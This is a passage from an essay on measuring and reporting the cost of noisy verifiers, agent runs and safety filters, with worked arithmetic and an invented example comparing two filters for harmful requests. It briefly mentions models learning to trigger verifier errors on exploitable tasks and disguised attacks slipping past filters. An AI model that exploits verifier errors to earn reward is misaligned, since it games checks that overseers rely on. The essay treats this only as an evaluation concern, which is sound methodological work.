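Gupta and Joshi end their survey of verifier noise by listing what future training studies should report. The list includes the verifier's version and settings, its false positive and false negative rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and a trusted score alongside the training reward. It also includes the final and best checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the random seeds or the variation between runs, and results for more than one model family.

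The list has no entry for the steps, answers or processor hours a run takes to reach a chosen score. This is an odd gap, because the survey's main finding about random errors is that they mostly slow learning, which those figures would measure. The list does serve its purpose, which is to let others reproduce a verifier's errors and compare results. The survey also collects the cost of some remedies. In one case, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

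Reporting the best checkpoint doesn't fill the gap, because a run that peaks early may have peaked at a low score, as the run with the weak model judge did in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Reporting the number of training steps each run takes to reach a fixed score would correct this. That run never reaches a target of 80%, and the four Qwen3 runs in which noise affected single answers or single test results also miss a target of 88%. Plesner and colleagues scored their models repeatedly during training, so they could add these figures without retraining.

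### Fixing the quality, then fixing the budget

An experiment that measures the cost of noise could go like this:

1. Choose a quality target before the first run, and a trusted way of measuring quality that the noise can't affect.
2. Choose at least three noise levels, including zero, and state the kind of noise. An error rate of 10% does far more damage if a model can learn to trigger the errors.
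3. At each level, let the method continue until it reaches the target or a generous cap. Count samples, tokens, training steps and human judgments separately, and name who pays for each.
4. Repeat the runs. Report how many reached the target, the median cost and a high percentile.
5. Fix the budget instead, and record the quality at each noise level.

Runs that continue until they reach a target show how the required compute and interaction vary with noise, and runs on a fixed budget show what results an operator will get if they can't exceed that budget.

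Runs that never reach the target need the most care. Suppose seven of ten training runs reach it after 80, 90, 100, 120, 150, 200 and 300 steps, and the other three are stopped at 1,000 steps without reaching it. If the developer drops those three, the average is 149 steps. If they are included, the median is 175 and the 90th percentile is above 1,000. The ten runs took 4,040 steps in total and produced seven successes, so a developer who restarts after each failure should expect to need about 577 steps per success. Dropping failures becomes more misleading as noise rises, because only the luckiest runs remain, and their average can fall even as the method gets worse.

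Failures that use little time and memory can distort the comparison in the other direction. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, both running on the older model gpt-4o-mini. NanoBot did at least as well with less time and memory on 18 of 23 tasks, but on ten of those 18, both agents failed and NanoBot failed sooner. On the ten tasks where at least one agent made progress, NanoBot came out ahead on eight, and the results on the other two were mixed.

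Their study is also a real example of the fixed-budget half of the design, although it adds no noise and its tasks aren't safety tasks. Each agent completed 6 of the 23 tasks, so a table of final results would call them equal. The picture changes once there is a limit on each task:

| Limit per task | Completed by NanoBot | Completed by OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 5 |
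| 60 seconds | 6 | 5 |
| 192 MiB of memory | 6 | 0 |
| No limit | 6 | 6 |

These results come from single attempts. When Salman and colleagues compared them with scores for the same tasks in their larger benchmark, about a third of OpenClaw's outcomes and over 40% of NanoBot's differed. Their records don't show whether the agents behaved differently or the scorer did.

Repeated runs of the same task also vary in cost, which a mean from a few runs does not show. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive runs on a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, and the variation was larger on problems that used more tokens. *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts an agent's remaining token use as a range, cites differences of up to 30-fold between runs of one task.

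Estimating a high percentile takes many runs, however. With five runs, there is only a 23% chance that the one using the most compute lies above the true 95th percentile, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. A single test covers hundreds or thousands of cases, which is enough to estimate high percentiles of token use per case. Training is harder to repeat that often. At the 64 processor-hours that Plesner and colleagues needed per run, 59 runs would take almost 3,800 processor-hours for each noise level. A training study can instead report the compute used in every run.

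### An invented example

This invented example shows how the design can change a decision. An operator must choose between two filters for harmful requests and wants 95% accuracy. The voting filter runs a small model several times and takes the majority vote, and the errors in its votes are independent. The large filter runs one big model, which uses as much compute as 20 calls to the small one, and noisy text lengthens both its input and its reasoning.

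| Noise in the requests | Small model is right | Calls, voting filter | Calls, large filter | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 3 | 20 | 95% |
| Moderate | 70% | 15 | 28 | 95% |
| Heavy | 56.7% | about 150 | 40 | 95% |

The cost of the large filter doubles, and that of the voting filter grows fiftyfold. If an evaluation reported only the last column, the two filters would look equally good. If it also reported costs for clean requests, the voting filter would look better because its cost would appear almost seven times lower.

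If the operator allows at most 40 calls per request, the large filter still reaches 95% accuracy at every noise level. The voting filter reaches 95% on clean and moderately noisy requests, but under heavy noise it has to stop at 39 votes, with about 80% accuracy.

Which filter is better then depends on the traffic. If 90% of requests are clean and 10% are heavily noisy, the voting filter without a cap averages 17.7 calls, compared with 22 for the large filter, and it uses fewer calls until the noisy share passes about 13%. Its median is 3 calls and its 95th percentile is 150. With the cap, it averages 6.6 calls, and its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 93.5%. The cap seems worthwhile unless the noisy requests are disguised attacks, because the filter then misjudges one attack in five.

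### Will cheaper computing solve the problem?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, falling costs would offset a fiftyfold increase in about 18 months, which raises the question of whether the increase is worth measuring.

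This is a good objection for some methods. After one year, the operator in the invented example could buy 520 calls with the money that used to buy 40, and the voting filter would reach its target under heavy noise. But the large filter would presumably get cheaper too, so the operator would still pay more for voting on noisy requests. Epoch AI's figure also describes the cheapest way to reach a score, which often means switching to a newer model. An operator whose certificate or calibration applies to only one model would have to redo it after switching.

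Price cuts help much less when the work grows exponentially. If noisy evidence multiplies the work in a debate by 11 at each level of argument, a 13-fold price cut lets the same budget cover about one more level. The same cut lets someone who solves a noisy parity problem by trying every secret add fewer than four bits to the secret's length.

As computing gets cheaper, human time makes up a growing share of what a noisy method costs, because a judgment that takes two minutes now will still take two minutes next year. This is a reason to report people's hours separately instead of converting everything into dollars.

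### Dollars, tokens, steps and hours

Costs are also hard to compare between machines, suppliers and dates. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Their rankings depended on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars.

Token counts aren't comparable across models either, since a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Step counts can also mislead, because an agent usually rereads its accumulated history at every call. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to that history, ten calls read 55,000 tokens and twenty calls read 210,000. Noise that doubles the number of steps then nearly quadruples the input tokens, and it nearly quadruples their cost too unless the provider charges less for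 repeated text.

Cost is still worth reporting. A report can give the number of calls, tokens and human judgments, name the model and hardware, and add a dated price, so that readers can recalculate the cost with their own prices. Waiting time has to be measured separately, under realistic conditions. Kapoor and colleagues decided that their time measurements might not be representative, because they ran hundreds of machines in parallel and may have hit providers' rate limits.

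The measurements also cost money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the cost of 242 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $46,000, or $190 per run. At that rate, testing one agent on one benchmark at three noise levels, with five repeats each, would cost around $2,850. Kapoor and colleagues skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost $20,000. But a team that already tests its agents under noise, as Rabanser and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did, has paid for most of this and would mainly have to publish the token counts.

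### Rare disasters and safeguards worth their price

For a rare and catastrophic failure, even a fiftyfold increase in cost may not matter. Suppose a failure would do $10 million of damage and a safeguard lowers its probability by one in a million per case. The safeguard is then worth up to $10 per case, while 150 calls cost about 5.5 cents at the price Li and Long paid per call.

This is a sound argument for spending more on checks, but an operator can follow it only by knowing in advance how much compute and review time the checks will need. Otherwise a fixed token cap or a review team of fixed size may cut off the checks that would have prevented the disaster. The argument is also a reason not to divide quality by cost to get a single score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time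 and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. A score for accuracy per dollar would hide that agent too.

Published costs may also put operators off safeguards they should adopt. Ordinary tests make this more likely, because they measure cost much more precisely than rare failures. If one filter misses one attack in 1,000 and another misses one in 10,000, there is a 58% chance that neither misses any in a test of 500 attacks. If that happens and the better filter costs ten times as much, the results will show a large difference in cost and no difference in safety. Evaluators can reduce this bias by stating the smallest difference in failure rate their test could detect.

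If an evaluation leaves out how much compute and review a safeguard needs, the operator will find out from the first bill or from a queue of unreviewed cases. By then, the quickest remedy is to lower the cap or switch the check off, without any measurement of how much protection would be lost.
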